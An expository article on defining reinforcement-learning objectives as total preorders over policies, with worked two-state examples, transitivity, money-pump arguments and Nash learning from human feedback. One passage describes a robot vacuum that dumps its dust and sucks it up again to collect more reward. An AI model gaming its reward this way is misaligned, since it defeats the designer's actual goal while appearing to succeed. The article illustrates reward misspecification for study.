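# Total preorders on policies as a way to specify objectives in reinforcement learning

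## What is a total preorder on policies?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in its surroundings. The agent's objective is usually to maximize the expected sum of numerical rewards attached to what happens. A total preorder on policies is a more general way to state an objective. It ranks all the policies, which are the ways the agent could behave. The ranking may contain ties, but it must compare every pair of policies, and if one policy ranks at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first must rank at least as high as the third. Every reward function produces such a ranking, and so do many objectives that no reward function captures.

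### Environments, policies and rewards

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the world in which the agent acts from the goal it is to pursue. The world is an *environment*, which has four parts:

$$E = (S, A, T, I).$$

Here $S$ is a finite set of states and $A$ is a finite set of actions. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and $I$ gives the probability of starting in each state. For a robot vacuum cleaner, a state might consist of its position, its battery level and the dust on each patch of floor, and the actions might be to move, to suck or to dock. $E$ does not specify which states or actions are good or bad. Textbooks more often use a *Markov decision process*, which is an environment with a reward function and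 a discount factor. Leaving those two out lets us vary the goal while keeping the environment fixed.

A *policy* is a rule for acting. In its simplest form it assigns to each state a probability for each action,

$$\pi : S \to \Delta(A),$$

where $\Delta(A)$ stands for the set of probability distributions over the actions. A policy of this form is *stationary*, since it depends on the current state and on nothing earlier. It is *deterministic* if it puts all the probability in each state on one action. A *history-dependent* policy may use the whole past, as when the vacuum cleaner avoids any room in which it once got stuck. Subramani and colleagues confine themselves to stationary policies because common learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, produce only those. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*,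 admit history-dependent ones, because they want results that hold whatever information the agent has at hand.

An environment and a policy together produce a *trajectory*, one complete sequence of states and actions:

$$\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2, \dots).$$

The starting state $s_0$ is sampled from $I$, the action $a_0$ from $\pi(s_0)$, the next state $s_1$ from $T(s_0, a_0)$, and so on without end. Because each step is random, the same policy can produce many trajectories.

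Only now do rewards come in. A *Markov reward* function attaches a number to each single transition,

$$R : S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R},$$

so that step $t$ earns $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ whatever happened before it. A reward for each gram of dust that the machine picks up is Markov. A bonus for entering the kitchen for the third time is not, unless the state itself includes a count of visits. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that comes $t$ steps from the start gets the weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35. The discounted sum along a trajectory is its *return*,

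$$G(\xi) = R(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2, s_3) + \cdots.$$

A policy's *expected return* is its average return over all the trajectories it can produce, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi, T, I}\,[G(\xi)].$$

Discounting keeps the sum finite, because if no reward exceeds $M$ in absolute value, no return exceeds $M/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a reward that depends only on the state and the action. They define a policy's *value* at a state as its expected return from that state, and $J$ as the average of these values over the starting distribution.

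The size of $J$ means little by itself. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that numerical rewards, such as a reward of 7, get their meaning from the preferences over behaviour that they represent. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every policy's expected return by ten, but the order of the policies stays the same.

### Orders, with and without ties

The basic relation is "at least as good as", with the symbol $\succeq$. Three properties matter here.

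- *Reflexivity*: $x \succeq x$ for every $x$. Everyone is at least as tall as themselves. "Taller than" is not reflexive, since nobody is taller than themselves.
- *Transitivity*: if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$, then $x \succeq z$. "At least as old as" has this property. "Beats" in rock, paper, scissors lacks it.
- *Completeness*: for any $x$ and $y$, either $x \succeq y$ or $y \succeq x$, or both. Any two parcels compare by weight. "Is an ancestor of" is not complete, because most people are neither ancestors nor descendants of one another.

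A *preorder* is a relation that is reflexive and transitive. Suppose someone looking for a flat counts one flat as at least as good as another when it costs no more and is no smaller. This relation is a preorder, but it doesn't rank a small cheap flat against a large expensive one. A *total preorder* is a preorder that is also complete, meaning that any two items can be compared. Ranking the flats by rent alone gives a total preorder, in which flats with the same rent tie.

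A relation is a total preorder if it is transitive and complete. Reflexivity doesn't need to be checked separately, because completeness implies it (let $x$ and $y$ be the same element). Subramani and colleagues call a complete relation "strongly connected", while Colaço Carr and colleagues call it "total".

Strict preference and indifference need no separate starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual construction of both from the weak relation:

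$$x \succ y \iff x \succeq y \text{ and not } y \succeq x,$$

$$x \sim y \iff x \succeq y \text{ and } y \succeq x.$$

In a running race, "finished no later than" is a total preorder on the runners. Its strict part, "finished before", is a *strict order*, in which no runner comes ahead of themselves. Runners who tie are related by $\sim$, and all the runners who share a place form an *indifference class*. In a total preorder, these classes never overlap, and for any two classes, every member of one ranks above every member of the other. A total preorder therefore amounts to sorting items into classes and ranking the classes. If every class has exactly one member, as in a race without ties, the relation is a *total order*.

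A total preorder allows indifference but not *incomparability*, where neither $x \succeq y$ nor $y \succeq x$ holds. Someone who compares flats only by rent is indifferent between two flats with the same rent. For someone who weighs both rent and size but has no rule for trading them off, a small cheap flat and a large expensive one are incomparable.

Some papers start from the strict relation instead. Skalse and Abate define the policy order of a decision process by $\pi_1 \prec \pi_2 \iff J(\pi_1) < J(\pi_2)$. This determines the full preorder, because in a total preorder $x \succeq y$ holds exactly when $y \succ x$ fails. An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Ho and others, 2021), uses "policy order" to mean a *partial* order on only the deterministic policies. Unlike a total preorder, a partial order in the standard sense can leave pairs uncompared and does not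 allow ties between distinct items.

### Objectives as total preorders

With these terms in place the formal definition is short. Write $\Pi^E$ for the set of stationary policies of an environment $E$. An *objective specification*, for Subramani and colleagues, is any collection of data $O$ that defines a total preorder $\succeq^E_O$ on $\Pi^E$. With Markov rewards the data are the pair $(R, \gamma)$, and the ranking is

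$$\pi_1 \succeq^E_O \pi_2 \iff J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_2).$$

Under this definition, $O$ can take any form. It could be a logical formula that trajectories satisfy or violate, several reward functions with a rule for combining them, or the ranking itself, written out. A language for stating objectives of one such kind is called an *objective-specification formalism*, and Subramani and colleagues compare seventeen of them. The ranking doesn't have to be sensible, and no algorithm has to be able to learn from it. It only has to be a total preorder, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the classical conditions for rational choice under risk, require a total preorder and add further conditions.

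Ranking policies by expected return gives a total preorder. For any two policies, $J(\pi_1)$ and $J(\pi_2)$ are finite real numbers, so one is at least as large as the other, and the ranking is complete. If $J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_2)$ and $J(\pi_2) \ge J(\pi_3)$, then $J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_3)$, so the ranking is also transitive. Different policies can tie, even though different real numbers cannot, because two policies can have the same expected return.

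The argument works for any function $J$ that gives each policy a real number. Colaço Carr and colleagues use the same reasoning for a score that is not an expected sum of rewards. Their score averages utilities when an unacceptable event has probability zero and uses a different formula when that probability is positive. Subramani and colleagues point out that most of the seventeen formalisms rank policies by a score. The other four start from a total preorder on some set, such as lists of several expected returns, and the ranking of policies inherits completeness and transitivity from that preorder.

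### The two-state example

An environment with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, also 1 and 2, illustrates these ideas. The starting state and every later state are each 1 or 2 with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does. Actions can therefore matter only if the objective depends on them directly.

A stationary policy in this environment comes down to two numbers: $p$, the probability of taking action 2 in state 1, and $q$, the probability of taking action 2 in state 2. Every stationary policy is thus a point $(p, q)$ in the unit square. The four corners of the square are the deterministic policies, and each can take its name from the action it prescribes in state 1 followed by the action it prescribes in state 2. Policy 21, for example, takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2. (An agent that alternates between the two actions regardless of the state has no place in the square,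 because its policy is history-dependent.)

Now add a reward. Let action 2 earn 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, let action 1 earn nothing, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. At each step the agent is in either state with probability 1/2, so the expected reward per step is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2p + \tfrac12 \cdot q = p + q/2$. The discount weights $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. Hence

$$J(p, q) = 10p + 5q.$$

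| Policy | Point $(p, q)$ | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 12 | (0, 1) | 5 |
| 21 | (1, 0) | 10 |
| 22 | (1, 1) | 15 |

In this environment, the ranking of the corners is $22 \succ 21 \succ 12 \succ 11$. If the agent instead started in state 1 and never left it, the same reward function and discount factor would give $J = 20p$, and the corners would fall into two classes, $21 \sim 22 \succ 11 \sim 12$. The definition refers to the policies of a given environment because the same pair $(R, \gamma)$ can yield different rankings in different environments.

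Back in the original environment, other objectives give other rankings of the corners:

- $22 \succ 21 \sim 12 \succ 11$ counts the states in which the agent takes action 2.
- $11 \sim 22 \succ 12 \sim 21$ favours doing the same thing in both states.
- $12 \succ 11 \sim 21 \sim 22$ singles out one policy and lumps the rest together.
- $11 \sim 12 \sim 21 \sim 22$ is indifference to everything.

Four items admit 75 total preorders. One puts all four items in a single class, 14 have two classes, 36 have three, and 24 have four. These 24 are the rankings without ties, one for each ordering of the four items. The 75 include every total preorder, whether or not a Markov reward can produce it.

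Few relations meet both requirements. A relation on four items is a list of sixteen yes-or-no entries, one for each ordered pair, so there are 65,536 relations. Only 355 of them are preorders, and only 75 of those are complete. A relation with the cycle $11 \succ 12 \succ 22 \succ 21 \succ 11$ is not a preorder. Suppose instead that one policy is at least as good as another exactly when it takes action 2 at least as much in both states. This relation is a preorder, but it is not total because 12 and 21 are incomparable.

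An objective has to rank every policy in the square, not just the four corners. Under $J = 10p + 5q$ no two corners tie, but randomised policies can tie with corners or with each other. For example, $(1/2, 0)$ has an expected return of 5, the same as 12. Each indifference class is the part of a line $2p + q = c$ that lies inside the square. Two objectives can rank the corners identically and still disagree about other policies. An objective that ranks policies by $p$ and uses $q$ only to break ties is also a total preorder on the square, and it gives the corners the same order as $J$, $22 \succ 21 \succ 12 \succ 11$. But it places $(1/4, 0)$ above 12, while $J$ places it below, since the expected returns are 2.5 and 5.

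## Why define an objective by a ranking of policies?

Most work in reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and assumes that some reward function fits whatever the designer wants. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives as it acts (quoted in Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes the hypothesis as a way to organize thinking about goals, much like the older expected utility hypothesis.

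If "goal" means "reward function", the reward hypothesis is true by definition. Testing it requires a definition of "goal" that does not mention reward, so *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* begins with the question of what a task is.

### Alice's task and Bob's reward

In the paper's thought experiment, Alice, a designer, has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent that maximizes reward. She first decides on the task, then writes a reward function, and perhaps picks a discount factor, to convey it to Bob. On this view, reward is a way to express a task, and what counts as a task is a separate question. Alice may know every detail of the environment and use that knowledge to define the task, while Bob has to learn about the environment by acting in it.

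Distinguishing a task from the reward function that expresses it helps to locate failures. Suppose Alice wants a clean flat and gives her robot vacuum cleaner a point for each gram of dust it picks up. If the robot learns to empty its bag onto the floor and suck up the same dust again, Alice's task was fine but her reward expressed it badly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar set-up, in which the agent optimizes a proxy reward $\hat{r}$ that only approximates the designer's own reward $r^*$. This is enough for studying bad proxies, but it represents the designer's preferences by a reward function from the start, so it can't be used to ask whether Alice could want something that no reward function captures.

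Designers also use rewards as "bread crumbs" that speed up learning, such as a bonus for each step towards the dock. Abel and his co-authors exclude this use and count a reward function as expressing a task when the policies' expected returns satisfy the task's requirements.

An experiment with a small grid world shows the difference between starting from a task and starting from a reward. The grid is four squares by three, with one wall, a goal square and a fire square. On each move, the agent has a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The usual reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The experimenters instead began with two acceptable policies, both very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent takes a safe sideways action and makes progress only by slipping. They computed a reward function from this pair of policies and trained an agent on it with Q-learning. Over 50 runs, the agent quickly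 learned one of the two policies. Under the usual reward, the learned policy came close but did not fully match either, because that reward makes other policies optimal and so expresses a different task.

### Four ways to define a task

The simplest way to define a task is to name one optimal policy. In the grid world, this might be the policy that reaches the goal fastest. This definition doesn't distinguish between the other policies, so walking straight into the fire counts as no worse than staying at the start forever.

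A *set of acceptable policies* divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable. Abel and his co-authors consider a strict version, in which all acceptable policies must tie for the highest expected return, and a loose version, in which each acceptable policy only needs a higher expected return than every unacceptable one. In the two-state example with $J = 10p + 5q$, the set {21, 22} meets the loose requirement, because both policies have higher returns than 11 and 12, but not the strict one, because 22 has a higher return than 21.

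A *policy ordering* ranks all the policies, and a *numerical score* also gives each policy a number. The table compares the four definitions on the corners of the square. Its last column shows the number of total preorders that fit each example under the loose version of acceptability.

| Definition | Example | Possible tasks of this type | Rankings that fit the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimal policy | 22 is the only best policy | 4 | 13 |
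| Set of acceptable policies | 21 and 22 are acceptable | 15 | 9 |
| Policy ordering | $22 \succ 21 \succ 12 \succ 11$ | 75 | 1 |
| Numerical score | 15, 10, 5, 0 | infinitely many | 1 |

If 22 is the only best policy, the other three can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties. If 21 and 22 are acceptable and the other two are not, each pair can be ranked in three ways, which gives nine rankings.

A score also contains the sizes of the gaps between policies. A ranking of the four corners discards these, but a ranking of the whole square keeps the part that affects choices. For example, the policy (1/2, 0) lies halfway between 11 and 21 and ties with 12, so 12 is halfway between them in value. Replacing $J$ by its cube gives the corners scores of 3375, 1000, 125 and 0. The gaps are then very different, but the ranking of the whole square is the same, so an agent choosing between policies would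 make the same choices under either score. Some rankings have no score at all, such as the ranking by $p$ with $q$ only breaking ties.

### The case for the ordering

Subramani and colleagues compare formalisms by the policy orderings they can produce, and give three reasons. The most practical is that training often stops before the agent has found an optimal policy. Take two objectives that agree on the best policy and disagree below it:

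$$22 \succ 21 \succ 12 \succ 11 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 22 \succ 11 \succ 12 \succ 21.$$

A perfect optimizer would choose 22 under both objectives. If training only gets as far as a choice between 21 and 11, the two objectives favour different policies. Sutton and Barto's textbook, which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan quote, makes the related point that an agent trying to maximize reward need never reach the maximum, and that what matters is that it keeps trying to get more.

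Subramani and colleagues claim only that an objective with the right ordering of policies is *more likely* to give a useful training signal than one with just the right optimum. They argue for this but did not test it experimentally. Even the right ordering can be hard to learn from. If the task is to find one particular deterministic policy and all the other deterministic policies tie, comparing those others does not help find it.

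Their second reason is that the ordering is the most fine-grained unit of comparison they know of. A set of acceptable policies comes from cutting a ranking in two and discarding the order within each part. If two formalisms allow the same cuts but differ in how they can order the policies on either side, comparing acceptable sets would miss the difference.

The third reason is that decision theory also works with orderings. It studies which preference orderings a utility function can represent, while Subramani and colleagues study which policy orderings a given formalism can represent. This similarity makes it easier to apply results from one field to the other.

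Policy Orderings, one of the formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compare, lets the designer write out the ranking itself, so by definition it can express every objective. Other formalisms can then be judged by which of these orderings they can produce. But writing out the ranking would be impractical. With ten states and four actions, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ deterministic policies to rank, and infinitely many randomized ones. A Markov reward function for the same environment needs at most 400 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their hierarchy is tractable to optimize in general, but they leave the trade-off between expressivity and tractability to future work.

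### Reward as syntax, preference as meaning

Abel and Ho explain how rewards relate to rankings using the linguistic distinction between syntax, which is how words combine into sentences, and semantics, which is what the sentences mean. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but describe the same event. In reinforcement learning, they treat rewards as the basic symbols, which combine over time and chance to form values. The meaning of both is a preference over policies.

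Rewards don't define an objective until someone chooses how to combine them. Abel and Ho's example reward sequence, 2, −1, 0, 4, and its reverse, 4, 0, −1, 2, both sum to 5, so they tie under a plain sum. With discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, the original is worth about 4.02 and the reverse about 4.65, so the reverse is better.

Different representations can also mean nearly the same thing but differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho compare the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more. The two favour similar behaviour, but cooking at home may be the better starting point for a plan, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Markov rewards have a similar practical advantage because they suit *dynamic programming*, a family of methods that compute the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

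The syntax used to express goals also matters when they have to be combined. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and on another occasion the big piece and a small pink one. Averaging its best routes for the two goals could send it straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals and then plan a new route. Rankings alone don't determine how to combine the goals, because when two rankings disagree, they don't specify how much of one goal to give up for the other. Reward functions can be added, although the designer still has to choose their relative weights.

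Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. Two years earlier, in *Three Dogmas*, they and Harutyunyan had called preferences just another language for goals and expected that there would be others. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) proposes open-ended evolution as a candidate for a different kind of goal-directed behaviour. A bacterium regulates its temperature and acidity within its lifetime, but these instrumental goals serve a terminal goal that operates across generations. A ranking of policies is a very general definition of an objective, but nobody has shown that it covers everything people might call a goal.

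### Does a ranking leave the agent anything to work out?

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) object to defining goals by behaviour. They start from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If a goal is a policy, or a ranking with that policy at the top, it already contains the solution. The agent only has to carry out the policy or re-express it, and intelligence surely involves more than that.

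A ranking of policies is also specific to one environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* shows that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will face before she can write his reward.

Bowling and his co-authors instead place preferences on *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and on probability distributions over them. These preferences make no reference to an environment. Once there is an environment, each policy $\pi$ produces a distribution $D_n^{\pi}$ over histories of length $n$, and the ranking of policies follows:

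$$\pi_1 \succeq \pi_2 \iff \text{for some } N,\; D_n^{\pi_1} \succeq D_n^{\pi_2} \text{ for all } n \ge N.$$

One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, its histories are always at least as good. It may do worse at first. (Bowling and his co-authors go on to prove which preferences over histories a Markov reward can represent.)

In the two-state example, suppose the goal is to take action 2 as often as possible, which ranks distributions over histories by the expected number of times action 2 occurs. After $n$ steps that number is $n(p+q)/2$, so the policies rank $22 \succ 21 \sim 12 \succ 11$. If the agent instead starts in state 1 and never leaves, the number is $np$, and the ranking becomes $21 \sim 22 \succ 11 \sim 12$. The goal is the same in both environments, but the agent has to learn which environment it is in to find out which policies best achieve that goal.

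The proposal addresses the concern about a single environment well, as long as the environments share the same observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues also extend it to cases where the designer, Alice, observes different things from the agent, Bob, so that she can have preferences about events he never sees.

The objection about computation is weaker against Subramani and colleagues' use of rankings. In their approach, the designer does not have to write out the ranking, because a reward function and a discount factor are enough to define one. Bob still has to learn how the environment works and search for a good policy. The objection does apply to someone who starts from the finished ranking, but even then Alice had to do the work when she ranked the policies.

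Deriving the ranking from histories also rules out some objectives. When the agent never leaves state 1, policies 21 and 22 produce identical histories, so they must tie. Bowling and his co-authors consider this reasonable, and for many goals it is. But Alice might want a vacuum cleaner that would stop if a child ran in front of it, even in a flat where no child ever appears. Two policies that differ only in whether they would stop for a child produce the same histories in that flat, so only a direct ranking of policies can prefer the safer one.

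The derived ranking may also fail to be a total preorder. Suppose the goal is still to take action 2 as often as possible, and one policy repeats the actions 2, 1, 1, 2 while another repeats 1, 2, 2, 1. The first policy is ahead by one after one step, the second is ahead by one after three steps, and the lead keeps alternating this way forever. Neither policy ever reaches a point after which it always stays level or ahead, so the two are incomparable, even though the preference over histories compares every pair of distributions. These policies are history-dependent in the two-state example, but the same happens with stationary policies in an environment that cycles through four states.

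## What does transitivity require of a ranking of policies?

Under Bowling and colleagues' rule, one policy is at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good from some point on. This rule can fail to compare two policies, but it is transitive as long as the preference over histories is transitive. For example, if A is at least as good as B from step 100 on, and B is at least as good as C from step 250 on, then A is at least as good as C from step 250 on. Other rules compare every pair of policies but aren't transitive, so they don't produce a ranking.

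### What transitivity rules out

Transitivity is a condition on "at least as good as", but it also constrains strict preference and indifference:

- If $A \succ B$ and $B \succ C$, then $A \succ C$.
- If $A \sim B$ and $B \sim C$, then $A \sim C$.
- If $A \succ B$ and $B \sim C$, then $A \succ C$.

In the mixed case, $A \succ B$ and $B \succeq C$ together imply $A \succ C$. Transitivity gives $A \succeq C$. If $C \succeq A$ also held, then $B \succeq C \succeq A$ would give $B \succeq A$, which contradicts $A \succ B$.

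With three policies, each of the three pairs can be ranked in either order or tied, so there are 27 complete relations. Thirteen of them are transitive. Of the other 14, only two are strict cycles, such as $A \succ B \succ C \succ A$. Six contain one tie, as in $A \succ B \succ C \sim A$, and six contain two ties, as in $A \sim B \sim C \succ A$.

The failures with two ties are easy to produce by accident. Suppose Alice estimates returns in simulation and treats any difference below 1 as noise. In the two-state example with $J = 10p + 5q$, the policies (0, 0), (0.08, 0) and (0.16, 0) have expected returns of 0, 0.8 and 1.6. Alice ties the first policy with the second and the second with the third, but ranks the third above the first. Her relation is therefore not a total preorder, even though her strict preferences contain no cycle. Rounding each return to the nearest whole number would restore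 transitivity, but it would also rank a return of 0.51 above one of 0.49.

An objective that scores each policy separately can't go wrong in this way, for the same reason that expected return can't. Around any three policies, the gaps in score cancel:

$$[J(A) - J(B)] + [J(B) - J(C)] + [J(C) - J(A)] = 0.$$

A cycle would need all three gaps to be positive. They cancel because a policy has the same score whichever rival it faces.

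### Rules that compare policies in pairs

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example modelled on a classic set of dice. Three policies each produce one of three returns, with equal probability:

| Policy | Possible returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

All three policies have the same expected return. Suppose Alice runs two policies once each, independently, and prefers the one more likely to get the higher return. A beats B in five of the nine equally likely pairings, because A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, while its 9 beats all three of B's returns. B beats C with the same probability, because 6 beats 3 and 5, and 8 beats all three of C's returns. C also beats A with probability 5/9, because 3 beats 2, and 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4. Alice's preferences therefore form the cycle $A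 \succ B \succ C \succ A$. Each policy beats the next by a margin of 1/9, so the margins around the cycle add up to 1/3, whereas differences between scores assigned to each policy would add up to zero.

Voting can produce a cycle even when nothing is random. Suppose three evaluators each have a Markov reward for the two-state example and rank policies by expected return. The first uses the earlier reward, with $J = 10p + 5q$. The second dislikes action 2 in state 1 but likes it in state 2, with $J = -5p + 10q$. The third dislikes action 2 in both states, with $J = -5p - 10q$.

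| Policy | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Third evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 5 | 10 | −10 |
| 21 | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| 22 | 15 | 5 | −15 |

Each column gives a ranking without ties. But the majority preferences form a cycle, because two of the three evaluators prefer 21 to 12, two prefer 12 to 11, and two prefer 11 to 21. Policy 22 beats 21 and 11 but loses to 12, so every deterministic policy loses to some other by two votes to one. Adding up the three returns would give a transitive ranking, $12 \sim 22 \succ 11 \sim 21$, but would require the evaluators' numbers to be on a common scale.

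*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation that majority preferences can form a cycle to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. Condorcet later formalized this observation as the voting paradox. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on language models. A search through triples of measures and triples of models found at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. A subject counted if it had even one cycle, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that a typical triple of models forms one.

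### The money pump

Bowling and colleagues defend transitivity in one line: "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". The best-known argument for this view is the *money pump*. Suppose Alice prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap what she has for something she prefers. A trader offers her C for her A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent. She accepts each offer and ends up with A again, three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

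An obvious reply is that Alice can avoid this by reasoning backwards if she knows all three offers in advance. She would accept the last offer, so accepting the middle one means ending up with A. She prefers C to A, so she declines the middle offer and keeps C, having paid one cent for something she wanted more.

A different sequence of offers makes her lose money even if she foresees the later offers. She again owns A, but now trading ends once she accepts any offer. The trader first offers to let her keep A and stop trading if she pays a cent. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B for free, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C for free. She would accept the last offer because she prefers C to A. Knowing this, she would accept the second offer because she prefers B to C. Knowing that, she pays the cent at the start because she prefers A minus a cent to B. She could have kept A for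 free by refusing all three offers.

Alice could escape by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it, but at the last offer she would have to turn down a swap she prefers. She might instead say that keeping A after turning down C is different from simply having A, in which case her preferences contain no cycle. Such distinctions are sometimes reasonable, but without a limit on them, any pattern of choice can pass as transitive.

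Other critics accept that the money pump works but doubt that it shows anything about rationality, since such traders are rare and Alice could avoid them. Defenders answer that the lost money is only a symptom of a conflict in her valuations, which exists whether or not anybody exploits it. This answer seems right for strict cycles, but the money pump argument is weaker against intransitive indifference. A trader could move Alice from the policy with return 1.6 to the one with return 0 through two swaps she considers even, then charge her to go back. But she is free to refuse an even swap, which also matters for incomplete preferences.

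### Choosing a whole policy once

A policy specifies what to do in every situation, including when a trader appears. If trades are actions in the environment, then "accept all three offers" is one policy and "refuse all three" is another. Both leave the agent with A, but only accepting costs money. Someone who chooses among whole policies and likes money can prefer refusing to accepting, without ever reconsidering. Cyclic preferences among A, B and C don't force her to choose a policy that spends money and still leaves her with A.

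She still has to choose a policy. If A, B and C are the only options, she prefers another policy to whichever she picks, so she cannot follow the instruction "choose the best policy". A knockout contest would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on the order in which the policies were compared. If two of the policies meet and the winner faces the third, the third always wins.

Training also rarely consists of a single choice. Many methods repeatedly compare the current policy with a changed version and keep the better one. With the three evaluators above, such a method replaces 21 with 22, 22 with 12, and 12 with 21, because two of the three evaluators approve of each replacement. After three replacements the agent is back to its original policy, and Alice has paid for the computing even though no trader has taken her money.

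### A mixture in place of a best policy

When every policy loses to some other, one remedy is to randomize. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that $\pi$ wins a comparison with $\pi'$, with ties counting as half a win for each. Munos and colleagues define the solution as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The inner minimum is $\pi$'s win probability against the rival most likely to beat it, and $\pi^*$ maximizes this probability. The definition describes a game in which two players each pick a policy and try to win the comparison. If the players may randomize over finitely many policies, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a solution exists. Because the game is symmetric, no rival can beat the solution more than half the time. When both players use $\pi^*$, neither gains by switching to another policy, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*.

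In the dice example, the solution plays A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Against A, it has an even chance when it plays A, a 4/9 chance of winning when it plays B and a 5/9 chance when it plays C, so its chances average to 1/2. For the three evaluators, the solution plays 12, 21 and 22 with probability 1/3 each. It has an even chance against each of these and beats 11 with probability 5/9.

In the voting example, the draw of a policy has to come before the vote. Mixing whole policies differs from using the stationary policy (2/3, 2/3), although both take action 2 equally often on average. If the evaluators compare fixed policies by expected return, two of them prefer (2/3, 1) to (2/3, 2/3).

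Scoring each policy by its lowest win probability against any available rival restores a total preorder, but unlike expected returns, these scores can change when a rival is removed. With all four deterministic policies available, each has a lowest win probability of 1/3, so they tie. Without policy 12, policy 22 beats both of the others and alone ranks first.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls this solution the *minimax winner* and credits it to work in social choice theory going back to Germain Kreweras in 1965. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues (2023) with first considering this form of learning from human feedback.

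Munos and colleagues brought it to language-model training. The usual approach asks people to compare pairs of responses, then fits a reward model that gives each response $y$ a single score $r(y)$. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Separate scores can't represent a cycle, so Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses as input and predicts which one a person would prefer. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the language model being trained generates one response, and a mixture of that model and its starting version generates the other. The preference model's prediction is the reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting version makes the equilibrium unique, and they prove that the current policy converges to it when policies are small enough to store as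 a table. Many earlier methods guarantee convergence only for an average of past policies, which takes a lot of memory to store when each policy is a large language model.

Munos and colleagues compared 14 models on a summarization task, using another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best Nash-MD variant beat a conventional reward-trained model in 59.8% of comparisons, although they warn that this is not a fair comparison of the two approaches. Their win rates contain a small cycle. The reward-trained model beats a self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model beats a third model 51.2% of the time, and that model beats the reward-trained one 51.0% of the time. Margins this narrow may well be noise. The best Nash-MD variant beats all 13 others, so choosing among the 14 doesn't require a mixture.

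Swamy and colleagues simplify the training by having a single agent play against itself, which they prove is enough because the game is symmetric. The agent produces several trajectories, and the reward for each is the share of the others that it beats. At any moment this reward gives a transitive ranking, but the ranking shifts as the agent's behaviour changes. In tests with three populations whose combined preferences over three options were cyclic, self-play found the right mixture almost exactly, while a reward model typically led to a single option. The other experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. With some preference labels flipped at random, the reward model did better than self-play on some of these tasks.

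Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture also reflects a divided population better. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that combine into a cycle. If the groups' sizes change slightly, a reward-maximizing policy switches from always giving one response to always giving another, but the mixture's probabilities change only slightly. Each user still receives only one draw from the mixture, though, and in the voting example two of the three evaluators would have preferred some other policy to whichever one is drawn.

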